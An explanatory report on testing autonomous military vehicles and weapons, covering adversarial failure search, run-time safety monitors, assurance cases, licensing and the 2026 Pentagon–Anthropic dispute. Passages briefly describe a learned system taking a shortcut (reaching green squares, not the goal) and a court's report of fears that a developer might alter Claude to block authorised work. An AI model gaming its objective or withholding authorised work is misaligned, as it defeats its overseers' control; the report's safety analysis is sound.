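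## How can test programmes find rare failures and limit those they miss?

Random trials are unlikely to reveal an error that happens once in a million uses, and the error may go unnoticed in combat. Haugh and colleagues therefore recommend that testers deliberately look for bad outcomes in some tests, then estimate how likely each one is and how much harm it would do.

Estimating the expected loss from failures matters as much as finding them. Suppose an unmanned truck carries supplies to troops. On one trip in 100 it scrapes a post while reversing, and the repair costs $200. On one trip in 100,000 it fails to detect a soldier crouching in smoke and kills them. If planners again count a death as a loss of $10 million, the expected loss is $2 a trip from the scrapes and $100 a trip from the deaths. A team that fixed the most common failure first would be working on the smaller loss.

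### Searching for failures

In adversarial testing, engineers search for the conditions in which a system fails. Haugh and colleagues suggest treating the truck's surroundings as an opponent in a game. A reinforcement-learning program sets the weather, obstacles and traffic in a simulator, and gets a reward whenever the truck fails. Engineers can then train the truck on the situations in which it failed and repeat the process. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, describes several versions of this idea for driverless cars, as well as "fuzzing" tools, which make many small changes to a scenario and use a score to decide which changes to pursue.

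Testers can run only a few live trials on a military range, so they have to choose them well. *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2017) describes the Range Adversarial Planning Tool, a program that helps them choose. It searches for performance boundaries, where a small change in conditions turns success into failure, because testers learn little from a trial that the vehicle is certain to pass or certain to fail.

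In the researchers' demonstration, a simulated undersea vehicle had to cross a two-kilometre area to a goal and then reach a recovery point before its battery ran out. The area contained three square obstacles, each 400 metres wide. The tool could vary six numbers, the east-west and north-south positions of each obstacle. If the vehicle's software estimated that the remaining route was too long for the battery, the vehicle abandoned the goal and turned back. Each simulated mission received two scores, one for reaching the goal and one for reaching the recovery point.

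The tool starts with a set of simulated missions and fits a statistical model to their scores. The model predicts the score for any untested arrangement of obstacles and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. The tool then picks arrangements where the predicted score changes steeply and the uncertainty is high, runs those missions, updates the model and repeats. In a simple version, it multiplies the slope by the uncertainty. An arrangement with a slope of 10 and an uncertainty of 0.1 gets a priority of 1, and one with a slope of 4 and an uncertainty of 0.5 gets 2, so the tool tries the second. When the search ends, the tool looks for missions with similar arrangements but different outcomes, which testers can then run on the range.

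Mullins and colleagues tested the search on artificial problems with known boundaries. With two inputs, it covered nearly the whole boundary in less than half the runs that evenly spread sampling needed. Adding a third input greatly increased the number of runs, a problem they acknowledge their method doesn't solve. On a grid with 20 values for each input, two inputs give 400 combinations and six give 64 million. Even running half of those would take far too long if each simulated mission lasted hours.

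The search can also miss a small pocket of failure surrounded by success. If no early mission falls near the pocket, the model predicts a flat, safe region there, and the tool is unlikely to run more missions in it. The bus with an unlucky pattern of shadows on its roof is an example.

Test results can also be hard to interpret. If a search makes the truck fail in 500 of 1,000 simulated trips, the truck's failure rate in service is not 50%, because the search deliberately chose bad conditions. Engineers can correct for this with importance sampling, but only if they know how often those conditions occur in service. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, argue that basic questions about testing with chosen scenarios remain open, including when to stop and how to estimate the remaining risk. They find that neither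 chosen scenarios nor ordinary mileage is always the better test.

For example, suppose the truck has one fault that causes a failure on one trip in 1,000, and 100 others that each cause a failure on one trip in ten million. If a search finds all 100 rare faults but misses the common one, fixing the faults it found reduces the failure rate by only about 1%. Ordinary driving would probably reveal the common fault within a few thousand trips. But if the common fault makes the truck scrape posts and the rare ones kill people, finding the rare ones is more useful.

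### Could the failure really happen?

A program that searches a simulator for failures will use any conditions the simulator allows, including ones that never occur in reality. Haugh and colleagues give the example of a weakness that appears only in heavy rain below −40 °C, which testers can safely ignore. Someone who knows the mission and the terrain has to decide which weaknesses can be ignored and estimate how often the more plausible conditions occur.

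Researchers have built part of this judgement into the search. In adaptive stress testing, which the 2026 survey describes, a program chooses disturbances that push the vehicle towards failure while trying to keep the whole sequence of events probable. It therefore favours a failure involving a pedestrian who hesitates over one involving a pedestrian who runs at 60 kilometres an hour. *Generating Useful Accident Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (2022) describes a method that starts from a real traffic scene and changes how the other vehicles move, using a model of how traffic normally behaves. After it produces a collision, it searches for a way the car could have avoided it, because a collision that no driving software could have avoided is of little use for improving the car.

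These filters are less suitable for war, where an enemy can make improbable conditions common. For deliberate attacks, testers should ask whether the enemy has the ability and resources to create the conditions, rather than how often they have occurred.

The surest check on a simulated failure is to repeat it with a real vehicle. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports eight track runs based on two failures found in simulation. The car broke the safety rule in five of them. In one, it braked for a pedestrian dummy, repeatedly inched forward while the dummy hesitated, and then hit it.

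*A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) reports that 62.5% of the unsafe scenarios in this kind of comparison led to real collisions. But that figure matches the five violations in eight runs, and only one of the five was a collision. With so few runs, the true share of violations could be anywhere from about a quarter to nine-tenths. The survey's figure for agreement on safe scenarios is more encouraging, at 93.3%, but one test that looked safe in the simulator, where the car came no closer than 5.85 metres, ended in a near miss at 1.94 metres on the track.

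Testers can't dismiss a simulated failure just because the real vehicle passes once. A vehicle that would fail on a third of attempts still has a two-in-three chance of passing any one of them. It would have to pass eight times in a row before testers could rule out a failure rate that high with 95% confidence.

### Finding the faulty part

After the truck hits a dummy, engineers need to find out why. The perception software may not have detected the dummy. It may have detected the dummy, but the reasoning software predicted that the dummy would stay out of the way. Or both may have been right, and the selection software rated swerving as the worse option. These crashes look the same from outside, but each needs a different repair. More training images of crouching people would not help with the second or third.

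Haugh and colleagues want testers to measure the software's internal states much as they measure temperature and pressure in an engine. They call this "cognitive instrumentation". For the truck, testers would record which objects the software detected, where it predicted they would go, which actions it considered and how it scored them. Engineers can then replay the crash in a simulator and correct one stage at a time. If the truck brakes when they give it the right list of objects, the fault was in perception. If it still doesn't brake, they correct the predictions and try again.

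Instruments can also reveal that a system passed a test for the wrong reason. Suppose the truck stops in front of a soldier because it has mistaken the soldier's shadow for a ditch. An observer would record a pass, but the truck might hit the same soldier on a cloudy day, when there is no shadow.

End-to-end systems are harder to instrument than modular ones. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) distinguishes modular systems, which have separate parts for perception and planning, from end-to-end systems, in which one learned model turns sensor data directly into steering. An end-to-end truck may never produce a list of objects that engineers could inspect or correct. Engineers can still record the model's internal numbers, but a person couldn't interpret a complete record, and a small selection might leave out the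 cause of a failure. The system could instead explain its own decisions, but testers would then have to check the explanations too.

Contract terms, rather than the technology, sometimes prevent testers from seeing how a system works. In *Trustworthy Autonomy*, Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) report that companies' trade secret claims have already made several otherwise understandable systems into black boxes for testers. They recommend that the military obtain rights to the decision software and the data it generates, and that systems have built-in recorders so that engineers can learn from exercises and real missions as well as trials.

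### Checking the training data

A fault in perception often starts in the training data. Haugh and colleagues mention image software that appeared to tell American military equipment from Russian but had learned which pictures were brightly lit. If the test pictures came from the same two collections as the training pictures, the software would do very well in testing and badly in the field. Ellis and colleagues describe a similar fault in reinforcement learning, in which a program seemed to have learned to reach a goal square but had instead learned to reach green squares, because the goal was green.

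Engineers can look for such shortcuts by changing only the suspected feature. If they darken the American pictures and the software starts labelling the equipment Russian, it is relying on the lighting. This test can find only shortcuts that someone already suspects, which is another reason to record what the software responds to.

They also need to compare the data with the conditions the system will meet. If the truck will make 30% of its trips at night but only 2% of its training images show night scenes, its average accuracy will be a poor guide to how it performs at night. Department of Defense guidance recommends separate data for training, tuning and the final test, with regular updates to the test data as conditions and threats change. Near-identical images have to be kept in the same set. Two frames taken a tenth of a second apart in the same video are almost the same picture, so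 if one is used for training and the other for testing, the software is tested on something it has effectively already seen.

Labels need checking too, and a random sample can miss the ones that matter. Suppose a million training images include 200 of crouching people, and half of those 200 are mislabelled. A random check of 1,000 images has about an 82% chance of including no crouching people. Checking all 200 would take less work and find the problem. Engineers should therefore give the most careful checks to the labels whose errors would do the most harm.

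None of this can show that the data represent a future war. At best, a military programme can record which terrain, weather and equipment its data cover, and treat anything else as untested.

### What a proof covers

Formal methods let engineers prove that software has a stated property instead of testing for it. Haugh and colleagues give an example of such a property: a weapon cannot fire while its turret is turning.

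In a simple version, the turret is either still or turning and the trigger is either locked or live. Of the four combinations, only a turning turret with a live trigger is forbidden. The turret may start turning only while the trigger is locked, and the trigger may go live only while the turret is still. A model checker is a program that starts from one combination, such as still and locked, and follows every change that the rules allow. Here it never reaches the forbidden combination, which proves that the turret cannot turn with a live trigger under these rules. If a programmer leaves out the rule about when the turret may start, the checker finds the fault and shows the steps that produce it, in which the trigger goes live and then the turret starts turning.

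The proof covers every possible sequence of commands, including ones that would not come up in a million trials, but only within the model that engineers built. A broken sensor could report that a turning turret is still, and the weapon would then fire while turning even though its software obeyed every rule. The proof also doesn't show whether the weapon is pointing at the right target. Engineers can't add "never fire on a civilian" to the list of properties, because nobody can define a civilian exactly in terms of pixels.

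Ellis and colleagues point out that many formal methods also have trouble with large state spaces, and that many methods for building provably safe robots guarantee their behaviour only in an unchanging environment. They calculate how many different colour images a small camera could produce at 256 by 256 pixels, a number with more than 470,000 digits. This doesn't make proofs about perception impossible, because a proof can deal with many images at once.

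Proofs have also taken a lot of work, and any change to the software may invalidate them. Claude's proofs about 123 software libraries suggest that engineers could soon use AI to prove many more properties and redo the proofs after each update. The best candidates for proof are small components with exact rules, such as a trigger lock or a safety monitor. Engineers would still lack an exact definition of what a civilian looks like, so they couldn't prove that a system will always recognise one.

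### Taking over in time

Testing and proof will miss some failures, so a programme must also limit the harm they cause. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio. An automatic system then rolled the wings level, pulled the nose up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

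*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this rescue as an example of run-time assurance. A monitor watches the aircraft or vehicle, a switching rule determines when the monitor must act, and a simple fallback takes control. In the F-16, the main controller was a person, but it could also be a neural network, because the monitor doesn't depend on how the main controller works.

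The unmanned truck could have a monitor that keeps it inside the fence of a test range. The forbidden condition is crossing the fence, and the fallback is to brake hard. The monitor can't wait until the truck reaches the fence, since by then it is too late to stop. Let *d* be the distance to the fence, *v* the truck's speed, *t* the delay before the brakes work, *a* the rate at which they slow the truck and *e* the possible error in its position. The monitor leaves the main software in control only while

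$$d > vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} + e$$

Suppose the delay is half a second, the brakes slow the truck by five metres per second every second, and the estimated position could be wrong by two metres. At ten metres per second, the truck travels five metres before the brakes work and ten more before it stops. With two metres added for position error, the monitor has to take over when the truck is 17 metres from the fence. At 20 metres per second, it has to take over at 52 metres.

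Hobbs and colleagues separate the states that break no rule from the smaller set of states that are safe. A truck 40 metres from the fence at 20 metres per second has broken no rule, but it will hit the fence because it needs 50 metres to stop. The monitor has to act before the truck leaves the safe set. In a gentler version, the monitor changes the command as little as possible, perhaps by limiting the truck's speed near the fence, instead of taking over completely.

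The guarantee holds only if the numbers are right. On wet grass, the brakes might work half as well. The truck would then need 25 metres to stop from ten metres per second. If the monitor took over 17 metres from the fence, the truck would go through it at about six metres per second. Engineers can set the rule for the worst ground they expect, but then the monitor will stop the truck earlier than necessary on dry ground.

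A monitor can greatly reduce the amount of testing. Suppose the truck must cross the fence on no more than one trip in a million. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing the whole system would take three million trips without a failure. But if the main software never heads for the fence in 3,000 trips, testers can be 95% confident that it does so at most once in 1,000 trips. If they then steer the truck at the fence on purpose 3,000 times and the monitor stops it every time, they can be equally confident that the monitor fails at most once in 1,000 attempts. Multiplying the two limits gives one in a million after 6,000 trips instead of three million, with at least 90% confidence that both limits hold.

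The multiplication is correct only if the monitor works as well in the situations where the software fails as it did in the trials. Heavy rain could both make the software fail and lengthen the braking distance, which would make the combined failure rate higher than calculated.

The monitor also doesn't become harder to check as the main software becomes more complex. Engineers needn't check it again every time that software changes, which makes it especially useful during development. The X-62A team relied on such a system when it changed flight software between flights. The trade publication ExecutiveGov describes a similar tool from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory that checks the commands passing between an aircraft's autonomy software and its autopilot.

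### When stopping is dangerous

Run-time assurance needs a safe fallback. For a car on a quiet street, that usually means stopping, but an aircraft can't stop in the air. The F-16's fallback was to climb, which works near the ground but doesn't land the aircraft or wake the pilot. A drone with faulty software might circle or fly home, but both require fuel, a working navigation system and clear airspace.

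Stopping may be the worst thing a vehicle can do under fire. Suppose a truck's monitor detects a possible obstacle on a road that the enemy is shelling. If the truck keeps going, it has a 2% chance of a serious crash. If it stops, it has a 20% chance of being destroyed, along with anyone nearby. A monitor that stops the truck would then put soldiers in more danger, even though it protects them on a test range. Similarly, holding fire is the obvious fallback for a drone hunting vehicles among civilians, but not for a ship under missile attack.

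Engineers could give the monitor several fallbacks, but it would then have to recognise which situation it was in, and the more it has to recognise, the more complex and harder to check it becomes. Designers may have to accept a fallback that works reliably but is sometimes the wrong response. For example, keeping 80 metres from other objects is a sensible safety rule for most boats, but not for the drone boat that capsized its towboat, because the two were tied together.

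An enemy can also exploit the fallback. If the truck always stops for a cardboard box, an ambusher can stop it by placing one in the road. Haugh and colleagues also point out that the fallback itself needs testing.

### When the monitor can't see the danger

The fence is an easy case because the monitor needs only a map, a position and a speed. To protect people, it also has to detect them. Suppose the truck's camera software misses 1% of people in the road and the monitor uses the same software's list of objects. As with two drones running the same model, the monitor then adds no protection for the people the software misses, because they aren't on the list.

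Even a fairly poor separate radar would help a great deal. If it misses 5% of people and its misses are independent of the camera's, both miss the same person only one time in 2,000. But some conditions affect both sensors. If mud covering both causes a fifth of the camera's misses, the truck fails to brake for about one person in 420. That is still a large improvement over the camera alone, but testers who assumed independence would underestimate the danger by a factor of almost five.

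Run-time assurance protects strongly against a machine going to the wrong place, but much less against it choosing the wrong target. A monitor can stop a weapon from firing outside a permitted area or towards a known hospital, because those rules depend on positions and maps. To catch the mistake of taking a farmer's van for a military one, the monitor would have to identify vans better than the main software does, and an extra sensor may not be enough for that. If engineers had a simple, reliable way to tell the vans apart, they would have used it in the main software. Haugh and colleagues expect that a monitor will sometimes have to intervene when a system misinterprets its surroundings, but acknowledge that such cases won't always be easy to detect.

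### What changed by 2025

In 2018, research on many of these methods had barely begun. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook recommends all of them and lists the drawbacks of each. Simulated opponents may not behave like real ones, for example, and instruments may produce more data than anyone can analyse. The Department doesn't claim that the methods guarantee success, and it says resources are lacking for instrumenting autonomous decisions.

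It also recommends a hazard analysis called STPA, which looks for dangers in how people and machines control each other. Analysts begin with the losses they want to avoid, such as a death or a wrecked aircraft. They draw a diagram of who or what can give each command. For each command, they ask what would happen if it never came, came when it shouldn't, came too early or too late, lasted too long, or stopped too soon. Finally, they look for ways each of these could happen.

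A team tried this after the required safety reviews and before test flights of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The team found another 50 safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the test procedures. Some handovers between the human and the software were ambiguous, and a manoeuvre meant to make one of them safe might itself have been unsafe. The same questions would probably have helped with the drone boat, where a command to unlock the autonomy mode came too early, while the boat was still near the dock. The method doesn't produce probabilities, and its results depend heavily on who does the analysis.

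The Department's other main addition is a testing sequence. Testers start with single components and run very large numbers of fast, approximate simulations, then use the results to choose a small number of slower, more accurate tests. If the two sets of results disagree, the simulation is usually at fault, so testers fix it and run it again before adding more of the system. Aircraft software can move from simulation to a small, cheap drone, then to a fighter such as the X-62A, and finally to the aircraft that will use it, according to one suggested progression.

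Testing also continues after the system enters service, because "many high-consequence failures occur at very low frequencies" and no earlier test could have found them all. The Department recommends continuous monitoring and "red teams" that try to make the fielded system fail. This takes people and money for as long as the system is in use and can disrupt operations.

Under the most debatable recommendation, the Department accepts weaker evidence about the rest of a system's software if the system has a validated run-time monitor. This is reasonable for the truck and the fence, as the arithmetic above shows, but it would be a mistake for harms that the monitor can't detect. For example, if a monitor keeps a drone inside a permitted area, the Department still needs full evidence about whom the drone attacks there.

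### From simulation to limited use

Porter and colleagues compare the final steps of testing with the training of junior doctors, who learn many skills but at first practise only the least risky ones under supervision. For the unmanned truck, a complete programme along these lines could look like this:

| Stage | What the team does | What would stop the programme |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hazards and data | Lists the possible losses, examines each command and checks the training data | A hazard that could kill has no safeguard, or the data leave out a condition the truck will meet |
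| 2. Components | Tests perception on unseen data and proves the monitor's logic | The truck's sensors miss people more often than the agreed limit, or the proof fails |
| 3. Simulation | Searches for failures, then estimates how often each would occur | A realistic failure exceeds the agreed risk, or the search keeps finding new kinds of serious failure |
| 4. Closed range | Repeats the worst failures with dummies, with no people in reach | The monitor fails to stop the truck, or the truck does much worse than in simulation |
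| 5. Supervised exercises | Runs slow daylight trips among troops, with a person ready to stop the truck | The supervisor has to prevent a serious accident, or troops misunderstand what the truck will do |
| 6. Limited use | Makes the same trips in service and records every intervention | The truck seriously injures someone, or interventions become clearly more common than in the exercises |

After a stop, the team finds the cause, makes a repair and repeats every stage that the repair could affect. Adding new training images would mean repeating the tests from the first stage, whereas a clearer warning light might require only another exercise.

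The team should write down its limits before it sees any results, because after years of work on the truck it will be tempted to excuse a failure. The Department similarly recommends recording the acceptable range of behaviour before deployment. For the last stage, the team can set limits on interventions, which are much more common than injuries. Suppose the monitor intervened about once every 500 trips over a long series of exercises. The team would then expect about two interventions in the first 1,000 trips in service. If the rate had not changed, the chance of six or more would be less than 2%, so if there were six, the team could withdraw the truck and look for the cause before anyone was hurt.

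During limited use, the truck can also practise tasks it isn't yet allowed to perform. Porter and colleagues suggest that a fielded system record what it would have done with its riskier functions. The truck might choose its own detour around a blocked road, for example, while a person chooses the one it actually takes. Engineers can then compare hundreds of such choices without risking a crash. The comparison won't show how other drivers would have reacted to the truck's detour, or whether the ground would have held the truck's weight, so the truck still has to try the new task on a closed range first.

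If the daylight trips go well, the team can add one new condition at a time. For night driving, the team would return to the first stage and check how many training images show people in the dark.

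## When is the evidence enough to put a system into use?

However well the unmanned truck does in trials, whoever decides whether to put it into service can make two mistakes. They can approve a truck that kills people, or hold back one that would have saved lives. The first mistake is easier to see because accident victims can be identified, but nobody can tell which drivers would have lived if the truck had entered service a year earlier.

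Suppose 12 soldiers a year die driving supplies along a dangerous road. A good self-driving truck would reduce that to two, saving ten lives a year, while a bad one would raise it to 40, causing 28 more deaths. To minimize expected deaths, the army should approve the truck if it is more than 28/38, or about 74%, sure that the truck is good.

The army can also wait for more evidence. If it is 80% sure the truck is good, putting it into service now saves 2.4 lives on average over the next year. If a three-month test would reliably expose a bad truck, testing first saves six, because the army gets nine months' benefit from a good truck and never uses a bad one. But if the test took nine months, testing first would save only two, and the army would do better to put the truck into service now.

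The army may do better still by starting now and watching the trucks closely. If it could recognise a bad truck within a month and withdraw it, starting now would save about 7.5 lives. Early use is therefore much easier to defend when a bad system can be detected quickly.

### Claims, evidence and doubts

No single test can establish the army's 80%. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016) describes a broader version that also covers security and effectiveness. Its argument connects an explicit claim to evidence, which can include proofs, test results, the system's record in similar conditions, and how its developers built it.

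Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for such arguments for Dstl, the British defence laboratory. They add "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim. Suppose the army wants to claim that the truck is safe enough to carry supplies along one road in daylight. Part of the case might look like this:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Doubt | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truck detects people in the road | It missed none of 3,000 standing dummies | Soldiers under fire may crouch | Run 300 more trials with crouching dummies |
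| It stops in time | It stopped in time in all 3,000 braking trials on dry ground | Rain lengthens the braking distance | Keep the truck off the road in rain |
| It will behave as it did in the trials | It runs the same version of the software | Engineers may update the software | Suspend approval after an update until the team repeats the affected tests |

Only the crouching dummies add evidence. The rule about rain narrows the claim instead, which is often quicker.

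Testing a doubt can leave the army less confident even when the truck passes the test. By the rule of three, 3,000 trials without a miss put the truck's miss rate for standing people below about 0.1%. If the truck also detects all 300 crouching dummies, its miss rate for crouching people could still be as high as about 1%. If one person in ten crouches, the upper limit on the overall miss rate is about 0.2%, twice the original limit. The original limit covered only standing people, but nobody would have noticed that if the doubt had not been raised.

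Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish evidence that a claim is false from a reason to doubt that the evidence supports it. A video of the truck hitting a crouching dummy would be evidence that the claim is false. The absence of any trials with crouching dummies is a reason to doubt the support for the claim, which may still be true. They also ask for a justification that the supporting claims are enough to establish the main claim. The case above has a gap here, because detecting people and stopping in time won't protect someone at the roadside if the truck swerves.

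Nobody has a settled method for turning a list of doubts into a probability. Bloomfield and colleagues call this "very much a research topic" and expect people to rely on judgement in many cases. That judgement may be biased, since the people who write the argument for a system often want it approved. Inviting outsiders to attack the argument should help, and Bloomfield and colleagues held two workshops to do this, with people from the Ministry of Defence and experts from the United States and Germany.

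A test can also stop providing independent evidence when it becomes part of the system it was meant to check. Tate and colleagues describe a bug in the Boeing 787's transponder software. A test for misaligned data packets became part of the software, which used it to detect and repair them. But nobody set a standard for the repair routine or monitored it during testing, so the developers didn't know how often packets were misaligned or how long recovery took.

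### Widening a licence

Tate and colleagues propose licensing an autonomous system as we license drivers, for stated missions in stated conditions. A driving licence lets someone drive a car but not a bus, and the examiner doesn't need proof that the driver will never crash.

Their example is a reconnaissance drone that plans its own flight paths. High winds push it off course and make it misjudge its speed, so it may hit trees, buildings or power lines. The drone could first get a licence for light winds over flat ground, where it has little to hit. Later it could get separate licences for stronger winds and for ground with obstacles, but not for both together, and finally a general licence.

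Each licence lets the drone do useful work while engineers collect evidence for the next one. If it completes 3,000 flights over flat ground without a crash, that is good evidence that its engine and radio are reliable, but almost no evidence that it can avoid trees. Another 300 flights among trees without a crash would suggest that its crash rate there is at most about 1%. That rate may be acceptable for a small drone over an empty forest, but not over a town.

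Tate (2019), in *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems*, adds that knowing why a system behaves well can justify licensing it for a wider range of situations. If records show that the drone turned away from a tree because it recognised an obstacle, testers have more reason to expect it to avoid a pylon, though they should still fly it near one.

A licence that limits a drone to light winds and flat ground protects people only if somebody enforces it. The drone or its operator has to detect when the wind is too strong, and a commander who urgently needs pictures may launch it despite the limit. Armies also can't restrict their fighting to those conditions. In an emergency, a commander may reasonably exceed the licence, but they should know that they are doing so and what evidence is missing.

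Licences can also expire. Tate and colleagues warn that when requirements change, the system has to be changed and then licensed again. They want systems that keep learning in service to be recertified periodically, and they doubt that testing these systems will ever end. They admit they can't say in advance how to carry out every step, and they set no general standard for how much evidence a licence needs.

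### Waiting for near-perfect cars

The best-known estimate of the harm from waiting concerns cars. *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, compares two policies: allowing automated cars to be sold when they are 10% safer than the average human driver, or waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Kalra and Groves modelled road deaths under many assumptions about the future.

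The policy of introducing autonomous vehicles early saved more lives over the long term under every combination of assumptions tested, and over the short term under nearly every one. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports a difference of thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

Autonomous cars would save few lives at first. About 35,200 people died on American roads in 2015, according to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*. If autonomous cars were 10% safer than human drivers and did a tenth of the driving, they would prevent about 350 deaths a year. Saving many more lives depends on the cars becoming common and improving, and introducing them early allows more time for both.

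A regulator following the early policy would have to know that the cars were 10% safer. By Kalra and Paddock's method, a fleet would need to drive about 51 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing this from deaths alone, which would take about 245 years at 4 million miles a week. The regulator would have to rely on injury data, simulation and judgement instead.

But the regulator may not need to be very sure. If the cars were 10% more dangerous than human drivers, they would cause about 350 extra deaths a year, as many as they would prevent if they were 10% safer. The regulator could therefore approve the cars if they were more likely than not to be safer.

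Public reaction could change this calculation. Uber's and Cruise's programmes ended after single crashes, and a bad launch could delay every company's cars by years. The total harm would then be far greater than the deaths the launch caused directly. Waymo's cars have since made the choice less pressing on city streets, where their 82% reduction in injury crashes meets the 75% standard for injuries. They have not yet met the standard for deaths.

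### The Pentagon's case for speed

The Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now also calls itself, made a similar argument in an AI strategy that Hegseth signed on 9 January. He describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins". He argues that the armed forces have to learn faster than their opponents by giving operators software, collecting feedback within days and sending out improvements. Slow approval, in his view, leaves troops with older tools than the enemy has. He concludes that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

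Hegseth wants the latest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release. He lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" that slow the department, along with contracting, hiring and restrictions on sharing data. A new board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him as saying that the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks".

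Hegseth is right that delay can kill. In the truck example, a nine-month test would cause more deaths than it prevented. Some testing also takes longer than it needs to. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, recommends shared simulation tools so that each programme doesn't have to build its own. It also recommends revising safety rules for trials of uncrewed vehicles, because a crash endangers fewer people when nobody is aboard. These changes would speed up testing without reducing the evidence, though the revised rules would need some exceptions to protect people nearby, such as the towboat captain in California.

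But the strategy contains no estimate of either risk in Hegseth's comparison. Its measures of success are how fast the department deploys AI, how much people use it and what it contributes to missions, and Hegseth does not ask for a count of serious errors. If managers get money for speed and use, they have a reason to overlook mistakes.

The 30-day target also applies equally to uses where errors do little harm and uses where they can kill. The strategy covers office software for three million people and AI agents that help with everything from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. Suppose a team ran 100 realistic trials a day for 30 days and the model never failed. Its error rate could still be 0.1%, which would be excellent for drafting memos but could mean five mistakes a day in a system that processes 5,000 targets daily. The Department of Defense's own testing guidebook, published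 a few months earlier, warns that black-box software has "unknown performance in untested scenarios".

### Anthropic's case for waiting

Anthropic, one of the department's suppliers, made the most prominent argument for waiting. It had an agreement with the department worth up to $200 million. The department had used Claude on the condition that it would not use the model for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, and wanted to replace these restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses".

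Anthropic's chief executive refused to supply the company's models for fully autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote on 26 February that frontier AI systems, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models, "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". But he thought such weapons might prove critical to national defence, and he supported the partially autonomous weapons in use in Ukraine. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the department on making the models more reliable, but the department had not accepted.

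Amodei's reasoning is close to the argument about asymmetric hazard. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic believed that Claude could not yet do this work reliably, given how grave a mistake could be. The company knows a lot about how its models fail, but Amodei's statement contains no error rates, so an outsider can't tell how far short the models fall or what result would change his mind.

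The department mostly replied that the decision was not Anthropic's to make. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. In April, Todd Blanche of the Justice Department said control of the military belonged to the president and Hegseth's department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

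Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the department, also raised a practical objection. He said the company had expected the department to call it in real time for permission to make an exception. A commander under attack can't wait for a company's approval. That is a reason to settle the limits before fighting starts, but it doesn't show whether the model is reliable.

Amodei's claim about reliability doesn't apply to every learned component in a weapon. A general-purpose model can take on a huge range of tasks, so its state space is very large. The software that steers a Ukrainian drone towards a vehicle the pilot has already chosen has one narrow job, and testers can easily see whether it followed the right vehicle. Someone could accept everything Amodei wrote and still approve that software. As of April 2026, the department was not publicly known to be using any frontier model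 inside an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

### The dispute in court

On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", meaning that an adversary might use its products to sabotage military systems. Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws.

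On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, but the court found it undisputed that the company can't access a model once the department has installed it. The department also tests each new version before approving it.

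An appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the department considered authorised. The ruling allows the Pentagon to keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defence work.

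On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it. The judges are deciding whether the government may blacklist the company, so neither outcome will settle whether its models are reliable enough for weapons.

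### Does the argument from cars apply to weapons?

Kalra and Groves could compare automated cars with a known number of road deaths. No comparable figure exists for how often soldiers attack the wrong target, because many of those mistakes never become known. Without such a figure, nobody can tell whether a weapon is 10% better than the people it would replace.

Automated cars and autonomous weapons also differ in who bears the risk. Automated cars endanger passengers and other road users, who are largely the people who benefit from safer roads. An autonomous weapon mainly protects the side that uses it, while much of the risk may fall on civilians in another country, who have no say in the decision. Suppose a weapon would save 10 of an army's soldiers but kill 15 more civilians. A government would approve it if it counted only its own soldiers, but not if it counted everyone equally.

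The harm from delay is also less certain for weapons than for vehicles. People die on the roads every day, but a ship's missile defences save lives only if someone attacks the ship. Suppose there is a 5% chance of war in the next year, and a new automatic defence system would save 200 sailors if war came. Waiting a year would then cause ten deaths on average. If the system also has a 1% chance of shooting down an airliner carrying 200 people in peacetime, using it now would cause two deaths on average, so the navy should go ahead. If that chance is 10%, using it now would cause 20 deaths on average, and the navy should wait.

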